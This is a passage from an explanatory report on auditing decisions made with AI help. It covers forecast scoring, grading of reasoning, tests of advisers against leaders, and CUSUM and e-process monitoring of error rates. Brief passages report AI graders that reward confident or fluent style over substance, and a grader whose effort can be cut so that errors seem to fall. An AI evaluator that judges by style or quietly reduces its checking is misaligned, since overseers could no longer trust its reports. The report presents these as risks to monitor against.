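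With only 80 disagreements a year, a bank can have people judge all of them. An AI grader is more useful for searching the 920 cases on which the officers agree, where people could read only a sample. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. It also found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. A similar checker could list suspicious files for the panel, but an empty list wouldn't prove that the decisions were sound.

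If the bank tracks an AI grader's findings over time, it has to hold the grader constant too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked figures in AI-written drafts against lines in companies' financial statements. It caught 32% of the planted defects when it could look up one line, 48% with three and all of them with nine. It also checked more when told that errors were more common. If a supplier reduced the grader's effort to save money, the loan desk's error rate could appear to fall by half. The bank should therefore fix the grader's version, instructions and effort, and keep running it on the same planted errors to check that it still finds as many.

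## Judging decisions that are few and unique

The strategy unit makes only 60 assessments a year, so it has no equivalent of a default rate. Its few results arrive late, and outcome bias makes them an even less reliable guide to the quality of its decisions. The unit therefore has to get more evidence from each assessment.

### Turning an assessment into forecasts

An assessment of whether a key supplier will survive a merger depends on several checkable predictions. The analyst might give a 90% chance that regulators approve the merger by June, 70% that the supplier is still in business in three years, 25% that it raises its prices by more than 10% within a year, and 15% that it closes its northern factory by December. Each prediction needs a date and a definition clear enough that people will agree on whether it came true. Four predictions per assessment would give the unit 240 a year.

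The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score. For a single forecast, it is

(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast that the supplier survives scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe, so exaggerating doesn't pay.

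A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful, as three analysts who answer the same ten questions can show:

| Forecasts | What happened | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.25 |
| 80% on five, 20% on the other five | 4 of 5, and 1 of 5 | 0.16 |
| 95% on the same five, 5% on the rest | 4 of 5, and 1 of 5 | 0.1825 |

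The analyst who always said 50% was perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts didn't help the leaders tell likely events from unlikely ones. The analyst who said 95% and 5% told them apart as well as her colleague who said 80% and 20%, but she was overconfident. Her score was 0.0225 worse than her colleague's, which is the square of the 15-point gap between her forecasts and how often the events happened.

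### How much a year of forecasts can reveal

Suppose the unit's mean score rises from 0.18 one year to 0.20 the next. Scores on single questions vary widely, typically with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the difference between the two years has a standard error of

√(0.22²/240 + 0.22²/240) ≈ 0.020.

The rise is only one standard error, so chance would produce a rise at least this large about one time in six if forecasting had not changed. The unit would need 960 questions a year, or four years of data on each side of the comparison, for the same rise to reach two standard errors. These figures are optimistic because the four forecasts about one merger tend to be wrong together. If scores within an assessment have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.025.

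Much of the variation comes from the questions, since some years are simply harder to predict. A second forecaster who answers the same questions faces the same surprises, so comparing the two removes most of that variation. Suppose a colleague without the AI also answers all 240, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8. The difference between their mean scores then has a standard error of

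0.22 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8))/√240 ≈ 0.009,

and a gap of 0.02 in a single year would be 2.2 standard errors. A change of 0.02 in the gap from one year to the next is only about 1.6 standard errors, and two years of data on each side would bring it to 2.2.

As with blind second decisions, both forecasters could get worse together, so outside forecasters who don't use the unit's AI are a better choice than colleagues who use it on other days. A fixed version of an AI would be cheaper, but its knowledge would become more out of date each year, which could make the unit seem to improve.

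The analyst and the AI also have to forecast separately. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) cites a test in which researchers showed the language model GPT-4.5 prediction-market prices, and its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. An analyst who sees the AI's probabilities first may copy them just as closely, and the comparison would then not measure her own judgment.

Someone other than the analyst should choose the questions. If a third of them were near-certainties with an average score of 0.03, the unit's mean score would fall from 0.18 to 0.13 even if its forecasting did not improve.

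### What such forecasts leave out

The Brier score gives a forecast of a price rise the same weight as a forecast of a supplier's collapse. It also can't show that an assessment left out the most important question, such as whether the organisation should depend on a single supplier at all. There is no agreed test for many strategic claims, such as the claim that a reorganisation will strengthen the culture.

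The largest gap is in checking forecasts for the options leaders reject. Before deciding whether to enter a country, leaders want to know what would happen if they entered and if they stayed out. The unit can forecast both outcomes, but because of selective labels, it can score only the forecast for the option they choose. If the AI makes the analysts too pessimistic about new markets, leaders may stay out of them and never discover the error.

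A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. Suppose an organisation tends to enter countries whose economies are already booming. A forecast that its other products will sell well in a country if it enters may be right even if entering does nothing for those sales. Alexander (2026) makes the same point about elections and the economy in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The organisation's leaders need a causal forecast of the difference their decision would make, and no single outcome can confirm one.

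### How AI forecasters compare with skilled people

On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. The main comparison is ForecastBench, which asks about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. According to Epoch AI, the questions come from prediction markets and from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts.

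Earlier in 2026, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, still led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. That gap is nearly as large as the decline the strategy unit is trying to detect. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them, built by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-market questions.

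Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. The institute used difficulty-adjusted scores to compare people and AI systems that had answered different questions, and it acknowledged that such comparisons become less reliable over time. The strategy unit faces a similar problem when it compares this year's scores with those from three years ago.

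Fresh human forecasts, however, give nearly the same result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though the four best individual forecasters were still human. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. In another Metaculus contest in summer 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems.

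Strategy work depends on conditional and causal forecasts, and the evidence on how well AI makes these is thinner. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters. To test causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which is impossible with a real merger.

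The strategy unit should record the AI's probabilities before an analyst revises them, and score both versions. If the AI's forecasts score an average of 0.17 and the revised ones 0.19, where lower is better, the revisions are making the forecasts worse. The analysts may still be useful, because they may contribute most to the parts of an assessment that no forecast covers.

### Grading the reasoning

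For those parts, the unit can have people grade the reasoning against written standards. US intelligence agencies have done this for years, under ODNI's *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Each agency has to evaluate its reports regularly, and the directive gives nine standards for doing so. A good report should:

- describe how reliable its sources are
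- explain how uncertain its main judgments are
- separate evidence from assumptions
- consider alternatives
- address what matters to the reader
- argue clearly and logically
- explain any change from earlier judgments
- make accurate judgments
- use charts or other visual material where it helps.

The standards have no formal titles, and people know them by one-word names such as "sourcing" and "alternatives" (National Intelligence University, 2024). Experts at a *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) agreed that the underlying ideas also apply in the private sector.

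Individual graders apply these standards inconsistently. In one test, 15 people with experience marking essays had two hours of training and then graded 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. A common measure of agreement is the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between reports rather than between graders. This share was only 0.37 for a single grader, 0.61 for the average of three graders, and 0.90 for the average of all 15. Dropping the standard on visual material, which the graders found unclear, raised the figure for three graders to 0.76. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* found that training can substantially improve both the agreement between graders and their agreement with experts.

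Suppose the true quality of the unit's assessments varies with a standard deviation of 4 points on a 31-point scale, and graders agree as well as they did in that test. With 60 assessments a year, the difference between two years' average grades has a standard error of about 1.2 points with one grader and 0.9 with three. Perfect grading would only reduce it to 0.7, because the assessments vary in quality. Three graders are therefore worth having, but a much larger panel would add little. The unit will still need anchor cases to detect whether all the graders have become more lenient together.

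Some graders in the test complained that the standards encouraged box-ticking. A report could earn marks for separating evidence from assumptions under neat headings even if it separated them badly, and could score highly for a clear message that didn't answer the question. It is also unclear whether reports with better grades contain more accurate predictions. The unit can check this by comparing each assessment's grade with its Brier scores. With 60 assessments, a correlation of 0.3 would be a little over two standard errors from zero.

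### Whether fluent writing earns undeserved marks

An AI can produce neat headings, balanced alternatives and carefully worded uncertainty whether or not there is much thought behind them. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which 373 consultants worked on a business problem that the designers chose to be beyond the abilities of GPT-4, the best model available in June 2023. Some used GPT-4, and some of those also received a short guide to prompting it.

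| | Correct answer | Average coherence grade |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 6.90 |
| GPT-4 and guide | 60% | 7.33 |

Anyone who judged the three groups by coherence would have ranked them in the reverse order of their accuracy. Today's models would probably solve the problem, but each new model still has problems it can't solve, and it is likely to write fluently about those too.

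Expert readers may be harder to impress. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines 2.1 million research papers posted online before peer review. Papers with more complex language were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores at a large machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The reviewers evidently gave AI-assisted papers no extra credit for elaborate prose, but it is unclear from the data whether they noticed weak research or simply disliked the style. The study also relies on estimates of which papers were written with AI.

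AI graders can also favour style. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a confidently worded version of a paper but rejected a hesitant version of it in 21% of reviews, and did the opposite in only 2.8%.

The unit can measure how much its graders reward fluent writing. It takes 20 assessments written before the AI was introduced and has the AI polish the wording without changing the evidence, the argument or the stated probabilities. Different graders then mark the original and polished versions without knowing which is which. If polishing adds 1.5 points, and average grades have risen by only 1 point since the AI was introduced, the reasoning has probably got worse. With 20 pairs the estimate would be rough, so the unit should repeat the exercise with new assessments.

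### When nobody tries the adviser's option

Forecasts and grades don't settle whether the leaders were right to reject a recommendation. If an adviser recommended entering a country and the leaders stayed out, each side can claim that entering would have proved it right. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) asks whether an outsider who watches many such decisions can tell which side is better informed. Its main example is a government and its opposition. One side knows everything the other knows plus something useful, but the outsider doesn't know which side that is.

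If both sides choose what they think best, the outsider may never find out. Suppose staying out of a country has a payoff of 2, and entering has a payoff of 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. Each side then favours entering when it thinks success is more than 50% likely. Each row of the table describes a third of all decisions, and the percentages are each side's estimate of the chance of success.

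| Leaders choose | Adviser recommends | If the adviser knows more | If the leaders know more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | Stay out | Leaders 40%, adviser 0% | Leaders 40%, adviser 40% |
| Stay out | Enter | Leaders 40%, adviser 80% | Leaders 40%, adviser 60% |
| Enter | Enter | Leaders 80%, adviser 80% | Leaders 80%, adviser 60% |

The outsider sees the same choices equally often whether the adviser or the leaders know more, and 80% of the entries succeed in both cases. Who is right matters in the middle row, where the leaders stay out. If the adviser knows more, the leaders are missing good markets, and if the leaders know more, they are avoiding bad ones. The outsider can't tell which from the outcomes, because the leaders don't enter those markets in either case.

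### A test that works when both sides choose at once

Babichenko proves that an outsider can identify whether the leaders or their adviser are better informed if both choose at the same time and care only about winning the comparison. With two options, the leaders' score rises by the payoff of the option they chose if the adviser recommended it too, and falls by that payoff if the adviser didn't. With n options, a mismatch lowers the score by the payoff divided by n − 1, because matching is harder. The leaders win if their long-run average score is zero or more.

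Take a simpler case in which entering has a payoff of 3 in half of all countries and 1 in the rest, while staying out always has a payoff of 2. If the leaders know which kind of country they face, they can choose at random so that the adviser can't gain. In a good country, they enter 40% of the time. If the adviser recommends entering, their average score is

0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0,

and it is also 0 if the adviser recommends staying out. In a bad country, entering two thirds of the time has the same effect.

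If only the adviser knows which kind of country it is, the leaders have to use one probability for both, and no single probability works. The best they can do is enter 40% of the time everywhere. They then average 0 in good countries, but in bad ones the adviser can recommend entering and they average

0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8.

Their overall average is −0.4, so the adviser wins by recommending the worse option. This shows that the test rewards being hard to match rather than giving good advice.

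The test allows the options and payoffs to differ from one decision to the next, so it suits a unit whose questions never recur. But it needs many decisions. In Babichenko's version for a limited number of decisions, the guarantee applies only from 16/δ⁴ decisions onward, where δ is the adviser's average advantage. With δ = 0.4, that is 625 decisions, which would take the unit more than ten years.

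### The cost of being judged this way

To do well on the test, the leaders enter good countries less often than bad ones. In Babichenko's own example, everyone knows that one option has a payoff of K and the other a payoff of 1. The leaders choose the better option with probability 1/(K + 1), which is 10% if K is 9. He proves that, with two options, no test that averages a score over decisions can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more of the payoff the leaders could have achieved than the half guaranteed by tossing a coin.

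More complicated tests can avoid nearly all of this harm. The outsider could apply the test only to decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward good results on all the others. The tested decisions become ever rarer, so the harm they do becomes negligible. However, collecting 625 tested decisions would take 390,625 decisions in all, or about 6,500 years for the strategy unit.

### When one side chooses after the other

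In most organisations, one side knows the other's choice before making its own. Babichenko proves that in this situation no test that averages scores can always identify the better-informed side.

There is one exception, which applies when the adviser goes first and one option is risky while the other is safe, with a known payoff, such as staying out for a payoff of 2. The outsider ignores the decisions in which the leaders stay out. When they enter, the outsider calculates how much better or worse the adviser's option was than the alternative. The leaders win if the adviser's recommendations are worse on average, and otherwise the adviser wins.

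This test also encourages bad decisions. Suppose the adviser recommends a country where the leaders know they will fail. If they stay out, the organisation keeps its payoff of 2, but the leaders gain nothing on the test. If they enter, the payoff falls to 1, but they prove the adviser wrong. The test also gives them no reason to enter a good country that the adviser recommended, because success there would count in the adviser's favour.

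If the leaders go first, even this exception disappears. An adviser who knows that staying out was a mistake can't prove it, because nobody observes what would have happened after entering.

### Recording rival recommendations

Babichenko also shows that these problems largely disappear if both sides must forecast the result of the leaders' choice. In the table of 40%, 60% and 80% estimates, the forecasts can be tested only in the countries the leaders enter. If the leaders know more, they say 80% and average a Brier score of 0.16, while the adviser says 60% and averages 0.20. If the adviser knows more, both say 80% and average 0.16. An outsider who awards ties to the adviser can therefore tell the two situations apart, which was impossible from the choices alone.

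The analyst's first judgment, written before opening the AI's draft, should therefore include a recommendation. The unit should store it with the AI's recommendation before the leaders decide. The analyst and the AI should also each forecast the result of every serious option, since neither knows which one the leaders will choose. The unit should keep the rejected recommendations too, and nobody should be able to edit them later. Otherwise, an adviser can wait to see what the leaders do and then claim to have preferred an option they rejected, whose result nobody can check.

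An office with an AI adviser differs from the model in several ways. Analysts usually care about more than beating the AI, and the AI isn't normally competing to replace them, so the proof for simultaneous choices doesn't apply directly. Ordinary work is closer to the case in which each side chooses what it thinks best, and in that case an observer may learn nothing from the choices alone. The AI and the analyst also each know things the other doesn't. The AI may have read every filing by a supplier, while the analyst has met its managers, so neither is better informed in Babichenko's sense. The model also assumes that outcomes arrive immediately and have a payoff everyone agrees on.

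Babichenko notes that if both sides take turns making the decisions, the outsider can simply compare their results. An organisation would be very unlikely to do this with a merger. But when the AI and the analyst disagree about something smaller, such as which of two cities to use for a pilot project, the leaders could toss a coin to decide whose recommendation to follow. Over several years, the results would show whose recommendations worked out better when the two disagreed, though a few dozen disagreements would be enough to reveal only a large difference.

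## Turning measurements into an alarm

Audits, planted cases and blind second decisions all produce figures that vary by chance, so somebody has to decide how large a rise justifies an investigation. Suppose graders at the loan desk read 300 randomly chosen decisions each quarter and count each unsound one as an error. They grade decisions instead of counting defaults because defaults can take up to two years to appear. The true error rate is 10% in the first quarter and rises by half a percentage point each quarter, reaching 14% in the ninth.

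### Quarterly comparisons and trends

With 300 audits in each quarter, the difference between the first two quarters has a standard error of

√(0.10 × 0.90/300 + 0.105 × 0.895/300) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. The real change is 0.5 points, a fifth of that. If the manager uses a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, this decline raises the chance of an alarm to only about 7%. Longer comparisons do better:

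| Comparison | True change | In standard errors | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter with second | 0.5 points | 0.2 | 7% |
| First quarter with ninth | 4 points | 1.5 | 45% |
| First three quarters with last three | 3 points | 2.0 | 62% |
| Trend over all nine | 0.5 points a quarter | 2.1 | 66% |

The trend is the slope of the straight line that best fits the nine results. If p_t is the share of errors in quarter t, the slope is

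b = Σ (t − 5) × p_t / 60,

where 5 is the middle quarter and 60 is the sum of the squares of (t − 5). The first and last quarters count most and the middle one not at all. The slope has a standard error of about 0.24 points, so a true slope of 0.5 is 2.1 standard errors from zero.

A trend quickly becomes easier to detect as the record grows, because later quarters add more data and lie further from the start. The same rate of decline is 0.9 standard errors after five quarters, 2.1 after nine and 5.0 after seventeen. After nine quarters, when errors have risen by two fifths, the test still has a one in three chance of missing the decline. It also works best when the decline is steady. If errors fell for a year and then rose for a year, the fitted line could be almost flat.

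### How many audits the bank needs

The number of audits needed in each of two periods, to tell an error rate of p₁ from one of p₂, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting changes in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. For 10% and 12%,

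n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056)/0.0004 ≈ 3,800.

At 300 audits a quarter, that is nearly 13 quarters in each period. Telling 10% from 15% takes about 680 audits per period, because the required number is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference. With a year of audits in each period, the bank would have 80% power to detect an increase only if the error rate rose to at least about 13.7%.

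The bank should therefore decide in advance how small a decline it needs to detect. If the share of unsound decisions rises from 10% to 12%, the desk makes 40 more of them among its 2,000 decisions each quarter. If those 40 are approvals, together they cost about 3 units when the businesses have a 15% chance of default and 18 units when they have a 50% chance. The bank might reasonably ignore the smaller loss and pay for several thousand audits to detect the larger one, so it helps if graders also record how bad each error is.

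### Building a CUSUM chart

These tests compare fixed periods, but nobody knows in advance when a decline will start. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart keeps a running total of the evidence and can raise an alarm after any decision. The designer first chooses an acceptable error rate and a worse one that the chart should detect, here 10% and 15%.

An error is 1.5 times as likely at 15% as at 10%, so each error adds ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405 to the total. A sound decision is slightly less likely at 15%, so it adds ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057. The total never goes below zero:

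new total = max(0, old total + 0.405 for an error or − 0.057 for a sound decision).

Ten audits with four errors might go like this:

| Audit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | sound | error | sound | sound | error | sound | sound | error | sound | error |
| Total | 0 | 0.405 | 0.348 | 0.291 | 0.696 | 0.639 | 0.582 | 0.987 | 0.930 | 1.335 |

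It takes about seven sound decisions to cancel one error. If the limit is 4, the total in the last column is a third of the way to an alarm. Four errors in ten decisions is unusual at a 10% error rate but will happen now and then, and the total will usually drift back to zero afterwards.

The floor at zero keeps the total from sinking during good periods. Without it, the total would fall by about 13 over a year of 1,200 audits at a 10% error rate, and a later decline in quality would first have to bring it back up to zero.

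*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) cites proofs that, when the error rates before and after a change are known, no other procedure with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter average delay in the worst case than this method. The proofs assume that the change is sudden. In the gradual example, the chart starts to climb on average only when the error rate passes about 12.4%, in the sixth quarter.

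### Where to set the limit

A low limit gives an early warning and frequent false alarms. The table gives approximate averages for the chart above, with the delay measured from a sudden jump to 15%:

| Limit | Time between false alarms | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,800 audits (6 quarters) | 180 audits (0.6 quarters) |
| 4 | 5,500 audits (18 quarters) | 260 audits (0.9 quarters) |
| 5 | 15,600 audits (52 quarters) | 340 audits (1.1 quarters) |

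Raising the limit by 1 roughly triples the time between false alarms but adds only about 80 audits to the detection delay. So a high limit is usually worth it, unless investigations take very few resources.

The gradual decline takes longer to detect. With a limit of 4, a rough calculation suggests that the alarm would typically come in the fifth or sixth quarter. The chart looks much better than the trend test at this limit because it allows more false alarms. Even if the error rate stayed at 10%, the chart would have about a 40% chance of a false alarm within nine quarters, against 5% for the trend test. A limit of about 6.2 would reduce that chance to 5%, and the chart would then detect the decline within nine quarters about as often as the trend test does. The chart's advantage is that the bank doesn't have to choose a date for the test or guess when the decline began.

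All these figures assume that the bank knows its original error rate. If it estimates 10% from a baseline year of 1,200 audits, the standard error is nearly 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 11%. If it is, a limit of 4 would produce a false alarm about every 2,000 audits instead of every 5,500. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, also found in simulations that a small initial dataset led to too many false alarms. Their method keeps re-estimating the baseline performance as data arrive and adjusts the limit to allow for the remaining uncertainty.

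### Adjusting for difficult cases

If the desk starts to receive harder applications, its error rate may rise even though the officers' judgment hasn't declined. Suppose the change in applications alone raises the rate from 10% to 12%. The chart with a limit of 4 would raise an alarm after about 930 audits on average, and the bank would investigate its officers needlessly.

A risk-adjusted chart gives each case its own weights. From the baseline year, the bank estimates each file's probability p of a wrong decision, using facts such as the size of the loan and the quality of the accounts. The chart then looks for a rise of the same proportion in the odds of an error on every file. Going from 10% to 15% multiplies the odds by 1.588, so the weights are

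- for a sound decision, −ln(1 + 0.588p)
- for an error, 0.463 − ln(1 + 0.588p).

| File | Expected error rate | Error adds | Sound decision subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 0.451 | 0.012 |
| Typical | 10% | 0.405 | 0.057 |
| Hard | 30% | 0.300 | 0.163 |

An error on an easy file is stronger evidence of decline than an error on a hard file, and a sound decision lowers the total more when the file is hard than when it is easy.

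The formula for p, like the baseline, has to stay fixed, or the officers' new errors would come to look normal for files of that kind. The formula also should not use the AI's risk score, because a new version of the AI could make the same file look harder.

*Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, a study of charts for surgery, found that even with adjusted weights, the mix of patients can strongly affect how often a chart gives false alarms. The bank should therefore recalculate the limit when the mix of applications changes. It can do this by simulating verdicts for the new files at their expected error rates.

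Surgeons often use a simpler display that adds up the difference between expected and actual deaths. Simulations in Steiner and Woodall's *Debate* (2016) showed that a risk-adjusted CUSUM detects changes much better. The paper recommends the CUSUM for raising alarms even where staff prefer to look at the simpler display. For a loan desk, "14 more errors than expected since January" is easier to explain to a manager than a CUSUM value of 3.2. Steiner and Woodall also warn that combining results over long periods before examining them can delay detection.

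### Bristol and Shipman

Two medical scandals in England provide a test of what such charts could have shown. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery in the 1980s and 1990s. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients before his arrest in 1998.

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues applied a close relative of the CUSUM chart to old records from the Bristol and Shipman cases. For Bristol, they used operations on children under one year old between 1984 and 1995, and the method could have raised an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart surgery had been published. For Shipman, it could have raised one in 1985 or only in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. They also examined a team of adult heart surgeons in London and found no significant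 departure from expected performance.

The twelve-year gap in the Shipman result shows how much the result depends on the comparison. An alarm at the end of 1985 would have come before most of Shipman's killings. According to Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, a woman he killed in January 1986 was the 65th victim on the later inquiry's list. But they stress that he could have been detected only in theory, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual family doctors' patients.

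The public inquiry into Shipman's crimes commissioned a more realistic test from Imperial College London. The researchers linked official records, which were available only from 1993, and ran CUSUM charts for 1,009 family doctors. By 1999, twelve of the charts had crossed the limit, including Shipman's. For the other eleven doctors, a large share of patient deaths occurred in care homes, which probably explained their results. According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, which later examined the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester, Shipman's chart in this analysis crossed the limit about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about him.

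England and Wales had more than 27,000 family doctors. If charts for all of them had crossed the limit at the same rate, they would have produced over 300 signals in seven years, nearly all with an innocent explanation. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using the charts for screening, then investigating cautiously in several stages.

These examples are encouraging, but they were easier than the loan desk's problem in two ways. The analysts knew where to look and chose their limits afterwards. Deaths are also unambiguous, and by 1998 there had been an estimated 224 more than expected among Shipman's older patients. A rise of half a point a quarter in unsound decisions would be much harder to detect.

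### Looking at the results at any time

A manager who tests for a change every week and stops at the first significant result will eventually find one by chance. This practice is also common in research. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant.

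In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a common method for monitoring AI products, which compares recent scores with a reference value and repeats a 5% significance test whenever a new score arrives. The method gave a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

An e-process avoids this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. Start with 1 unit of play money and bet against the claim that the error rate is at most 10%. After each error, multiply the money by 1.5, and after each sound decision, multiply it by 0.944. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

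0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1,

so the game is fair and nobody can expect to profit from it. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units to 1 in 20. The manager can look every day for ten years, and the total chance of a false alarm will still be at most 5%.

The logarithms of the multipliers are the CUSUM weights (ln 1.5 = 0.405 and ln 0.944 = −0.057). Unlike the CUSUM, an e-process has no floor. If the error rate is 15% from the start, the money reaches 20 units after about 260 audits on average. But if the desk first has a good year at 10%, the money shrinks to about two millionths of a unit, and a rise to 15% would then take about 1,300 audits to detect. An e-process with a fixed start is therefore a good way to test whether decisions have been worse than a standard since some date, such as the arrival of a new AI version,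 but a poor way to detect a decline that begins years later.

Shin and colleagues combine the two ideas by starting a new e-process at every observation. This no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms. To guarantee an average of at least 5,500 audits, the CUSUM limit would have to be ln 5,500 = 8.6 instead of 4, and the delay after the error rate jumps to 15% would be about 640 audits instead of 260. But the guarantee holds even if the verdicts aren't independent, as long as the chance of an error never exceeds 10% before the decline. Shin and colleagues tested their method on the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that had been losing heavily. With a guaranteed average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms, the method detected the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron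 James returned.

A manager may also want to know how high the error rate is. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable only if she looks once, at a time chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however often she looks. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. After 1,200 audits that found 12% errors, an ordinary interval would extend about 1.8 percentage points either way, and one from a typical confidence sequence would extend nearly 3. A confidence sequence for a single rate also assumes that the rate stays constant.

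*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses that assumption to detect change. The method starts a new confidence sequence every month and raises an alarm when no single value lies within all of them. Xu used records of 1.3 million loans to apply it to models that predict which American homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance than a model predicts, but its scores may identify them just as well as before. Xu therefore takes each month's number of early repayments as given and examines only which loans were repaid early.

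For a model left unchanged since 2015, this method signalled in April 2018 that the model's scores had become less closely related to early repayment. A test with a fixed start in January 2016 never signalled. Xu also examined monthly changes in a standard measure of accuracy, the chance that the model ranks a loan repaid early above one that wasn't. For a regularly retrained model, 78% of the variation in this measure between 2004 and 2015 would have occurred even if the relationship between the scores and early repayment had stayed constant. Managers who react to each month's accuracy figure would mostly be reacting to chance and to changes in the set of loans.

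The loan desk could use the same idea to avoid mistaking a recession for bad judgment. It would take the number of defaults as given and check whether the officers had recorded higher chances of default for the loans that failed than for the loans that were repaid. A recession that multiplied every borrower's odds of default by the same factor would not affect the result.

### One chart or many

A single chart for the whole desk can hide a decline in one kind of case. Suppose restaurants make up a tenth of the audited files, and the error rate on them rises from 10% to 30%. The overall rate rises only to 12%, and the desk's chart would need about 930 audits to raise an alarm, which would take three quarters of the year. A chart for restaurants alone would need about 50 audits and take less than two quarters. Li found a more extreme case in a simulation where quality fell slightly on one topic.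 A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fall, but separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same number of expensive checks.

Splitting the audits into ten sectors doesn't cause more false alarms. Each chart averages one false alarm per 5,500 of its own audits, so ten charts that each get 30 audits a quarter will together produce one every 18 quarters, the same as the single chart. False alarms become more frequent when the bank uses the same audits in several charts. If it also kept charts by officer, loan size and AI version, it would have one false alarm every four or five quarters. A bank with fifty such desks would have nearly three a quarter from the main charts alone.

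The usual remedy is to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of charts. With ten e-processes and a total chance of 5%, each would have to reach 200 units instead of 20. That slows detection on every chart, so the bank should keep the list of charts short and write it down before monitoring starts. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that detection is fast when the chosen measure matches the change that occurs, and that a poorly matched measure may have almost no chance of detecting it. For the loan desk, one overall chart and a few for the largest sectors are probably a reasonable compromise.

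### When people act on the predictions

Charts based on outcomes have a further problem, because people act on the AI's warnings and so change the outcomes. Suppose the AI flags 100 approved loans, each with a 20% chance of default, and a phone call to the borrower halves that chance. Officers phone 50 of the borrowers in the first year and 80 in the third.

| | Phoned | Chance of default without a call | Defaults among phoned | Defaults among the rest | Total |
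|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50 | 20% | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Third year, loans no worse | 80 | 20% | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Third year, loans worse | 80 | 25% | 10 | 5 | 15 |

In the second row, the AI's warnings seem to have become less accurate, although only the number of calls has changed. In the third row, the officers have approved riskier businesses, but the extra calls hide this completely.

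If the bank knows each borrower's chance of getting a call, it can weight the borrowers it didn't phone, just as it weights the would-be refusals it approved at random. Their 10 defaults in the first year then represent 20, and their 5 in the last row represent 25. The chart should use these weighted figures. The correction fails if officers phone the borrowers who worry them for reasons they don't record, because the borrowers they don't phone are then safer than average. Choosing some of the calls at random would prevent this.

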